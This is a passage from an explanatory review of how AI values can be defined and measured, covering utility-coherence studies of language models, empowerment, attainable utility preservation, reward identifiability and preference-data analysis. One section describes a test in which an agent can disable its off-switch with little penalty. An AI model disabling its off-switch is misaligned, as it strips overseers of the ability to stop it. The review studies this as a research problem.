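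But even when a model is nearly indifferent between options, small differences between them may produce a ranking that looks meaningful. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated part of the study with an added option to express indifference, and the main original findings about the value of lives in different countries did not replicate. This casts serious doubt on whether the ten-to-one rate describes anything the model favours, but it has little bearing on the low rate of circular choices among the 500 outcomes.

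The original team had also checked that the utilities were robust to changes in language, punctuation and phrasing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They asked five models, including the fairly recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The models ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

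Exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Calculating these rates requires a zero point, and Trhlik and colleagues used "no change". Some of the largest shifts may come from outcomes that a model rates close to this point, since dividing by a number near zero magnifies small differences. But other changes would matter to an overseer whatever the zero point. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

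A speechwriter may also express views she doesn't hold, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in what the model favours from a change in what it predicts the user expects. Wording can have a large effect even when the task stays the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other.

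A value, as defined here, should also affect what a system does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their favourite outcomes in return for high-quality work. The models did no better work than when they were offered outcomes they disliked, or nothing. They may already have been doing their best, or may not have believed the offer, so the result doesn't prove that their choices reflected no motive, but it does mean that coherent answers are weak evidence of one. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore studies choices between real tasks, and cites another study of revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence.

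Using a language model to write down a *person's* utility function has a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences, such as how much that person would pay for a flight or a hotel room. The judgements had large inconsistencies, so no single utility function could reproduce them.

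On this evidence, an overseer could use fitted utilities to check that a model ranks a saved life above a cash prize, but should not rely on them to predict how many lives it would trade for one or how it would choose in an untested task.

### Empowerment

A utility function requires a ranking of outcomes. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent can influence what happens, whatever it prefers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, traces the idea to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005. They treated the link between an agent's actions and the later state of its surroundings as a communication channel. Empowerment in a state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

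$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later state, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits one can learn about the action from the later state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions.

Suppose the resident wakes at two and reads the message from the hospital. By three she could be at the hospital, at her sister's house, on the phone to the ward, or back in bed. If she can reliably bring about each of these outcomes, her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the assistant keeps the front door locked, she can no longer reach the hospital or her sister's house, so two outcomes remain and her empowerment falls to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A door that opened and closed at random would not raise her empowerment much, because empowerment measures only how much the outcome depends on her actions.

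The definition applies to a person, a dog or a program, but the number of bits depends on how we divide the world into states. If we also record which of two lamps she leaves on, we get eight states and 3 bits, even though she may not care about the lamps. The number also depends on the period we choose. A sleeping person can bring about almost nothing in the next five minutes, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment over that period would wake her whenever a parcel arrived.

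Empowerment also leaves out what a person knows. Suppose the assistant hides the hospital's message while she gets a glass of water. She could still go to any of the four places, so her empowerment is still 2 bits. But she doesn't know she has a reason to go out, and most people would say the assistant had taken an important choice away from her.

Even so, researchers have used the idea to train assistants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train programming assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the real decisions to the programmer. The assistant doesn't need to infer the programmer's goal. The researchers take code that people have written and use a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. They keep the longest stretch whose cumulative probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to supply such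 stretches. Suppose the next three lines have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The cumulative probability is 0.95 after one line, 0.86 after two and 0.26 after three, so the assistant should stop after two. Under certain assumptions, this calculation gives an approximate upper bound on the empowerment in the text the assistant completes.

Predictability is an imperfect sign that a decision doesn't matter. Most people accept the default privacy settings on a new device, so a similar assistant could fill them in with high confidence, even for a user who would have wanted to change them. The method also needs a language model's predictions of what people will write, which come from human text.

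Ordinary assistants may instead disempower the people who use them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations on a large scale and found meaningful potential for this. It warns that training for short-term satisfaction may unintentionally favour behaviour that disempowers users in the long run. For example, a resident may give high ratings to an assistant that handles all her messages, but gradually become less aware of what is in them.

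Testing for such effects tends to reintroduce human concepts. In one part of *HumanAgencyBench*, a simulated student asks for guidance on a problem but doesn't want to be given the answer. The assistant scores well if it explains the background and lets the student finish the work. Giving the answer might let the student reach more states by the end of the evening, so a count of reachable states doesn't explain why giving it is worse. The explanation involves learning and the purpose of education.

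### Attainable utility preservation

Another proposal is to define a cautious agent by what it leaves possible. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a penalty for actions that change how well an agent could pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) writes the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

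The designer picks $N$ auxiliary reward functions, which stand for goals the agent might have had. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect after taking action $a$, and $a_0$ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for its real task and $\lambda$ determines how cautious it is. The division by $\text{Scale}(s)$ is necessary because rewards, like utilities, have no natural unit.

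Suppose the assistant has two auxiliary goals, delivering the message by noon and keeping the hall light on. If it does nothing, it can still collect 10 points for each. If it deletes the message, it can collect nothing for the first goal and 10 for the second. The penalty is 10, so with a scale of 20 the assistant loses $0.5\lambda$. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it also applies to gains in ability. The assistant would be penalized for acquiring the resident's bank password, because it could then achieve many goals better than before.

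The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents with randomly generated auxiliary rewards completed their tasks and avoided side effects, although nobody had specified what counted as a side effect. The original tests took place in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner where the agent could not retrieve it. Such a push reduces the agent's ability to pursue many different goals, so even random goals are enough to discourage it.

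One test case exposed a loophole. The agent would shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward was one point for each step it remained on. With a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch at once was worth 10 points. Waiting one step was worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch then, so the penalty for disabling was only 1. Comparing the two courses after a longer period of inaction, when the agent that disabled the switch is still running and the other is off, produces a much larger penalty.

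The choice of baseline can favour one kind of behaviour without anyone stating a value. For an assistant that handles messages, doing nothing means staying silent, so silence never incurs a penalty, even when the hospital calls. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also point out that the penalty protects the agent's *own* ability to pursue other goals. An assistant that locks the front door can unlock it again, so it incurs almost no penalty, even though the resident loses two of her four options. Their own method considers what other agents could achieve, so it penalises locking the door, but it requires a model of those agents' aims.

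### A concept of value for minds in general

These vocabularies assume that we already know what the agent is choosing between. Gordon Worley, a writer on AI alignment, began with a formal statement of what it is for an AI to share a person's preferences, and found that this assumption was the hardest part to defend. Because people's preferences are often incomplete or circular, he dropped utility functions and used only an ordering. An AI $A$ is aligned with a human $H$ over a set of choices $X$ if, for all $x$ and $y$ in $X$,

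$$x \precsim_H y \;\Rightarrow\; x \precsim_A y$$

The condition requires the AI to like $y$ at least as much as $x$ whenever the human does. As written, this is too easy to meet, because an AI that is indifferent between all options likes each at least as much as every other, and so counts as aligned with everyone. The condition also requires the AI to be indifferent wherever the human is, which Worley did not intend. Using strict preference on both sides fixes both problems.

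Worley himself worried that the human and the AI may not divide the world into the same options, so there may be no shared set $X$ for them to order. He proposed a more general concept, the "axia", which is any object of an agent's conscious experience considered as something the agent can prefer or not. Each agent has its own axias and its own rough ordering of them. Alignment then requires that the AI's ordering follow its model of the human's ordering, and that the human's model of the AI's ordering fit her own ordering. The second condition gives her some way to tell whether the AI is aligned.

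This makes explicit the difference in ontology that utility functions leave hidden in the list of outcomes. But Worley assumes that any real AI will be conscious. An overseer who can't tell whether her assistant is conscious can't tell whether it has any axias. Even if it does, the definition doesn't help her find out what they are.

Worley objected that the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong's approach to inferring human values favoured a human view of the world and might exclude useful categories. Armstrong replied that this was deliberate, because he was trying to work out what *humans* value and human interpretations were the most relevant to that. Worley accepted that this would produce a better model of human values, but still thought that a concept of value drawn only from humans would make it harder to understand how a very alien mind might reason about them.

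The two positions are largely compatible. A designer who wants an assistant to respect a family's wishes needs to know what the family means by them, and human concepts are the natural way to understand that. But the same concepts may mislead an overseer who wants to know what the assistant actually favours.

### Mammals and other living things

A less abstract way to widen the concept is to look at what humans share with other animals. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural development. For the first part, they draw on a book by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each involves particular brain regions or chemical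 systems, although the evidence on play is less precise. The panic system, for example, produces a young animal's distress when it loses its mother.

Sarma and Hay suggest these systems as a starting point for an AI that learns what people value by watching them. With a better first guess, the AI might need fewer examples and make fewer dangerous mistakes. They also hope that some disagreements between cultures are shallow, since people who share the same basic emotions may disagree about particular ways of satisfying them. For example, if one friend wants Indian food because she likes spices and another wants Italian because he likes noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit both.

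This vocabulary applies more widely than the manners of any one society. It could help explain why news of a sick relative matters more than news of a parcel, and much of that explanation would also apply to a dog. But it describes the resident, not the assistant, which has no brain regions for care or grief. Sarma and Hay warn against assuming that an arbitrary AI will resemble people. They propose that designers build in some of the resemblance, so their vocabulary is a poor choice for describing a system whose designers did something else.

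In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen looks for a still wider basis. He defines values as "systematic preferences", or criteria by which an agent consistently judges some options better than others. This is close to the definition used here, and it applies to a trained system as easily as to an animal. He traces values to every living thing's need to maintain itself. A bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarcer or poison more concentrated. An animal spits out a bitter berry because its sense of taste substitutes for natural selection, so the animal rejects the poison before it can be killed by it.

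Heylighen argues that such mechanisms never combine into a single score. Taste, pain, fear and social norms each assess part of a situation, at different levels and over different periods. He also thinks nobody could write a complete utility function for the real world, because the relevant factors interact in more ways than any physical computer could evaluate. This is a strong objection to programming an assistant with a full list of outcomes and their utilities. It is a weaker objection to *describing* the assistant with a utility function, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires only that the assistant's choices fit such a function, not that the assistant calculates one. The experiments with changed contexts are better evidence on whether its choices fit one.

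Self-maintenance gives "good" and "bad" a meaning for bacteria, dogs and people without relying on human concepts. On Heylighen's account, this doesn't work for current AI systems, because they do nothing to preserve themselves and acquired their preferences from human text, training feedback and users' requests. The assistant systematically prefers to hold parcel notices, but this habit doesn't come from any need of its own. An overseer who wanted to know the habit's purpose would have to look at the human choices that shaped it.

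## What do human preference data determine about values?

The maker of the night-time assistant has a record of its raters' choices. Each entry contains a message, two possible responses and the rater's choice of the better one. Suppose the record had millions of entries and no rater ever pressed the wrong button. How much would it determine about what the raters value, or what an assistant trained on their choices would value?

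### What a comparison fixes

Developers usually interpret such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assigns each response a reward $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If holding a parcel notice has a reward of 2 and announcing it has a reward of 0, raters should prefer holding it about 88% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 10 give the same percentage. So the data determine the differences between rewards but not a zero point, as with utilities.

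Raters also compare responses to the *same* message, so an arbitrary constant can be added to the rewards for all responses to that message. Adding 50 to the rewards for both responses to a hospital call doesn't change the prediction of which one raters will prefer. If waking the resident scores 60 and holding a parcel notice scores 2, an overseer can't conclude from these scores that the hospital call matters more.

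Even the size of the difference depends on an assumption about how reliably raters choose what they value more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$. The number $\beta$ measures this reliability. At zero, people choose at random, and as it grows they approach always choosing the option they value most. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A difference of 2 with $\beta = 1$ predicts the same choices as a difference of 1 with $\beta = 2$, so calculating the difference requires assuming a value for $\beta$. Unless the record identifies the raters, it also can't distinguish noise from disagreement. If 88% of choices favor one option, the raters could all be slightly inconsistent,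 or 88 in 100 could always choose that option while the other 12 never do.

More data would not remove these ambiguities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. They also analyse how much this matters for different uses of the reward. An unknown constant is harmless if the assistant only has to choose between two responses to one message, because it doesn't change their order.

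### Different rewards, same behaviour

When an assistant acts over many steps, its reward function can change much more without affecting what it should do. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, with $\gamma$ again the discount on future reward. *Potential-based shaping* assigns every state a number $\Phi$, its potential, and changes the reward to

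$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the assistant gets 10 points when the resident reads an urgent message and nothing for waking her. Waking her takes one step and reading takes another, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the total is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Suppose we then give the state "awake with the message unread" a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. The assistant now gets $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points for waking her and $10 - 10 = 0$ when she reads the message. The total is still 9, but anyone who inspected the new reward function would think the assistant valued waking people and did not care whether they got their messages.

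The assistant can't exploit the change by waking her again and again. If she goes back to sleep without reading, it loses 10 points one step later, which cancels the 9 it gained. The same cancellation happens on any path, because each potential that one step adds is subtracted at the next:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Over a long period the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts the total for every course of action by the same amount and the best course stays the best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999. They also proved that shaping is the only kind of addition that always preserves the best behaviour. For any other kind, there is some reward and some environment in which it changes the best behaviour completely.

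An overseer can't compare two reward functions by comparing the numbers they assign. She could train an agent on each and watch what it does, but *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can mislead her. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both rankings send the agent to A, so it appears to have learned the right one. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the outcome the user likes least.

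Gleave and colleagues instead compare the reward functions directly, with a measure called the EPIC distance. They first convert each function to a standard, or canonical, form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises the potential of $s$ by one point, the first term falls by one point and the term $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by one, so the changes cancel. The other terms cancel changes in the potential of $s'$ and any constant. All shaped versions of a reward function therefore have the same canonical form.

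The second step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions and convert it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Multiplying either function by a positive constant does not change the correlation. The distance is 0 for functions that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one function when the other is correct. This limit also holds in environments that work differently from the training environment, provided the chosen transitions cover what the agents would do there.

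The random draws are a weakness because they include transitions that may be impossible, such as the resident being asleep in one moment and at the hospital in the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function can assign inaccurate rewards to transitions so unlike its training data, and these rewards then affect the result.

The EPIC calculation doesn't refer to humans, but it requires both reward functions to use the same list of states, and it measures whether they agree without showing what either one rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models that are close together and using other methods to interpret one model in each group, which would provide some guarantees about the rest of the group.

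### When people do not choose what they value

So far we have assumed that people tend to choose what they value more. Suppose the resident reads messages in bed until two every morning and complains of being tired. Her friends would probably say that she values sleep but lacks self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer can't establish this from her behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

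They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and lapses. If $\pi$ is what she does in every situation, a pair fits her behaviour whenever $p(R) = \pi$. At least three other pairs fit:

- A rational planner with reward $R$. She values exactly what she does, including staying up until two.
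- An anti-rational planner with reward $-R$. She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option by her own standards.
- An indifferent planner with zero reward. She values nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

Any reward function fits the resident's behavior if we choose a suitable planner. This ambiguity is far more serious than ambiguity about scale or shaping. The EPIC distance between $R$ and $-R$ is 1, the greatest possible, and an assistant that acted on the wrong one would do the resident as much harm as it could. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the resident would do in every situation.

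When theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair $(p, R)$ by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given a program for any pair that fits the person's behaviour, a few more lines can run the planner on the reward, record the resulting behaviour, and attach it to an indifferent planner with zero reward. A few lines can also build a reward function that gives one point for whatever the person does. The programs for these degenerate pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Two minus signs turn $(p, R)$ into its anti-rational twin, and two more turn it back, so there is no general reason for the sensible version to be shorter.

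They also suspect that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this but don't prove it. It would have to specify each bias precisely, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions that people judge differently. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

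The sign of the reward matters to an assistant meant to serve the resident, because the assistant separates her reward from her planner and acts on the reward alone. Physics is different, though one could object that the argument proves too much because we could also add two cancelling minus signs to any physical theory, and simplicity works well for physicists. Both versions of a physical theory make the same predictions, so a physicist never needs to know which is correct. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a similar distinction between treating something as an agent to predict it and doing so to learn and satisfy its preferences.

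Inferring a reward requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People already make these assumptions about one another, and they probably share them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. In the resident's case, one might assume that people seldom want to be exhausted, or that a plan she makes calmly at noon is better evidence of what she wants than what she does at one in the morning.

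### Which assumptions would be enough

The assumption that people seldom want to be exhausted is about creatures that tire. The assumption about calm planning is less specific to humans, because it could apply to any agent with limited time to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose building on assumptions of this second kind. On their account, which they call resource rationality, many apparent errors come from using limited computing power sensibly. Habits, for example, reduce the need to plan when time is short. This account narrows the range of plausible planners and gives more weight to choices that people made after longer thought.

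They think this may avoid the problem, and it does exclude the planner that always picks the worst option. But it does so by assuming that people are trying to get what they value, so it still relies on a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had also considered the approach. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

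Another reply uses models of how people understand other minds. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A Bayesian model starts with probabilities for his possible desires and beliefs and updates them based on what he does. Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that he wants tuna, and that he picks the wrong can 5% of the time. After seeing him take the anchovies, we should put the chance that he wanted tuna at about 32%. If we had started at 99% because we knew he hates anchovies, we should still put it at about 84%.

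We can infer one value from another in the same way. If Miriam values avoiding flu and believes that a vaccine helps, we can infer that she values being vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. If flu has a value of −100 and Miriam thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated has a value of 6 for her. A utility function could record that 6 but not the reason for it. If we know the reason, we can predict that she would no longer value the vaccine if she learned that she was immune.

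This would help the assistant with situations that no rater saw. If the resident values news of her sick father, the assistant could infer that she would want to be woken if an unknown number called from his street. However, the inference assumes that she pursues her ends fairly sensibly, and the estimate of Ben's tastes also needs a source. Bayesian models use normative assumptions well, but they don't derive them from behaviour.

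### Turning choices into readable principles

Preference data are often ambiguous in a milder way, even though nobody seriously believes that raters are anti-rational. If raters choose the longer of two answers, they may value length, or they may mistake length for quality. To tell which, a developer first has to discover that length affected the choices.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for compressing a set of choices into a short list of principles. A language model looks at pairs of responses and proposes reasons for each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each would have picked the response that the rater picked. The proposals that match the rater most often become the "constitution". The team then gives the constitution to a language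 model and counts how many of the original choices the model reproduces.

Inverse Constitutional AI tests a method for extracting a constitution, meaning a list of written principles, from preference data. Given 30 pairs with choices based on three arbitrary rules (cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream), the method often recovered principles close to the originals. Real human choices are harder to use as a test because language models have already learned to agree with typical raters, so the paper also reverses every choice in a set of human data. A model agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one drawn from 65 other pairs. The effect of a constitution still depends on the model that reads it. GPT-4o could follow these principles, but the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same text.

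The principles also exposed preferences that no developer would have written down. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, a principle favoring the "overly lengthy" response matched the visitors' choices in 57% of the cases where it applied. In another dataset, a principle favoring numbered lists matched 73% of the relevant choices. These regularities are modest, and Findeis and colleagues stress that they are only correlations. Raters may never have thought about length, and several constitutions can explain the same choices equally well.

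*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly raters favour particular traits, with positive scores for traits they reward. Wordiness scored 0.34, 0.26 and 0.16 in three datasets. Politeness scored 0.14 and 0.15 in two of them but only 0.01 in choices from the voting website.

### What raters turned out to reward

Asking a language model for reasons may miss unexpected patterns. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the responses instead. They convert each response in a pair to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses data as a few active features, then represents each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature. A regression then estimates how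 much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

The analysis covered seven datasets and left out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. Some raters had written down their reasons, which the method did not use. In 60% of those cases, the stated reason matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

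Some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found are large:

| Feature of the response | Source of the choices | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | LMArena, the renamed Chatbot Arena | +19 |
| Refuses the user's request | LMArena | −31 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF, a dataset on helpful and harmless answers | −14 |
| Neutral tone without partisan language | PRISM, conversations on contentious topics | +9 |
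| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | Reddit | +10 |
| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment, answers written to reflect diverse values | −34 |

These datasets can contradict one another. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, whereas LMArena users often voted for the answer that complied, so mixing the two gives a model conflicting training signals. Averages also hide disagreements between people. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) gives more reason to expect a common vocabulary, reporting that a fairly small set of preferences captures much of the variation between people and holds across topics.

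The result on sustainability shows how a readable description can mislead. The raters were probably penalising answers that strayed from the question, not expressing hostility to environmental concerns. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, and mark down an answer to someone who wanted to know about it.

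Readable features can still help a developer correct a model. The researchers reversed the verdicts in the 1,000 LMArena examples where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where chance is 25%, and the model's other abilities did not get worse.

A dataset can reveal a preference only if the paired responses differ in the relevant way. If the assistant's raters never saw a response that woke the resident, their choices contain no information about when she should be woken. Movva and colleagues can check for this before anyone rates the responses, because the first two steps of their method use only the responses themselves.

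### Which of these features are specific to humans

Formatting, refusal and uncertainty are reasonable candidates for agent-general concepts. A program that knew nothing about people could detect headings and bold text from the characters alone. Refusal requires little more than the idea that one agent asks for something and another does or doesn't provide it, and uncertainty can be expressed as a probability. Recognising partisan language, however, requires knowing which phrases take sides in particular human disputes, and recognising encouragement requires some idea of what people find heartening. Politeness is at least as specific to humans as these two.

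A feature can be easy to identify without human concepts even when the reason for rewarding it depends on human traits. Lists, for example, presumably appeal to readers who scan a page with their eyes and get tired. An alien investigator could predict the preference for lists from the layout of the text, but would need to learn about human attention to understand why people have it.

The features that are easiest to describe without human-specific concepts, such as length and formatting, are also the ones that developers tend to regard as biases. This may be partly because Movva and colleagues excluded mathematics and coding questions, where raters reward correct answers. Correctness in arithmetic is about as independent of human culture as any standard could be.

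Neither method could have found a feature that people have no words for. Findeis and colleagues test only principles that a language model has put into a sentence. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if another model can use its description to predict, to a statistically significant degree, where the feature is active. Their results show that human words can describe much of what raters reward, but they can't rule out that raters also reward features people have no words for.

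### Preferences as a stand-in for values

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, even a complete list of rewarded features would not be an account of what the raters value. They call "preference" an extremely thin concept because it means only that someone ranks one option above another. It doesn't distinguish between liking an option, being disposed to choose it and judging it best overall, and it leaves out the reason for the ranking. Without that reason, a developer is unlikely to predict a person's judgments of new options in a way the person would endorse. The reasons usually involve thick concepts such as helpfulness, honesty or health.

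They also object that preferences may be incomplete. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither better, yet not regard them as equally good. A rater who has to pick A or B can't report this, and the Bradley-Terry model would treat her hesitation as a small difference in reward. Rewards that depend only on the present state are also bad at representing commitments over time, such as keeping a promise, unless the state includes a record of the promise.

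These criticisms apply to most of the field, if the review by Smart and colleagues is a fair guide. They judged that 87% of the 94 papers they reviewed used some form of utility maximisation and 90% treated values as measurable. They classed 66% as having a thin conception of values and 3% as having a thick one, but their annotators agreed only about 53% of the time, so the exact split is unreliable. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of raters.

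Smart and colleagues also question the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger language models have more coherent utilities. Developers train these models with methods based on rational choice, so it may be unsurprising that the models fit utility theory. This is a reasonable objection to treating the result as a discovery about minds in general. But the result wasn't inevitable, because training a chatbot to write answers that raters like doesn't guarantee that it will choose consistently between things as different as a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

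The thinness of preferences is also an advantage, because any agent that chooses can have a ranking, whether or not it has a body or a culture. A ranking is therefore one of the few things we can ascribe to a person, a dog and a program in the same sense.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep the ranking but model how people arrive at it. In their proposal, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. For a message at two in the morning, the evaluations might cover how much rest the resident would lose, how much she would want to know the news at once, and whether the decision is hers to make. An overseer with access to all three could see that the assistant held the hospital's message because it gave too much weight to rest, which a preference for silence alone would not reveal. The first evaluation needs only facts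 about the resident's sleep, and the second needs facts about what she cares about. The third raises the question of what people owe one another, which the neutral definitions of "considerate" could not avoid either.

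## Do humans and machines arrive at the same concepts?

An assistant that weighs the resident's rest against her wish for news needs something in its model of the world that corresponds to each. Designers can't simply copy their concepts into the assistant, because it learns its own from data and may later revise them. If its concepts differ from theirs, a value they stated in their own terms may no longer refer to anything in its model.

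### When the ontology changes

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. It now has a better model of the world but no way to tell which states in that model are good.

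The designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a thermometer reading, because these stay the same when the model changes. But the designers care about the room, and an agent that values only the reading could satisfy its goal by warming the thermometer. De Blanc therefore looks for a way to translate the old utility function into the new ontology.

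His small example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. If $\phi(t \mid s)$ is the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $t$, the translated utility is

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_0(t)$$

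A good mapping should let us use either model to make the other's predictions. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of a step there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc's program searched for the mapping with the least mismatch. It matched the ends of the new model with the ends of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, as we would hope.

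The translation is easy here because the agent can detect when it is at an end of the corridor. If its goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same mapping would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. Nothing in the structure of the two corridors shows that standing in the middle is worth half as much as standing in the second cell. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

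The night-time assistant could have a similar crisis. Suppose its designers gave it two states for the resident, asleep and awake, and a better sensor then shows that she often wakes for a few seconds and forgets it by morning. If a soft chime causes one of these brief awakenings, has the assistant woken her? People would probably ask why waking her matters and conclude that the chime did no harm because she was neither tired nor annoyed, but the two-state model doesn't include that reason.

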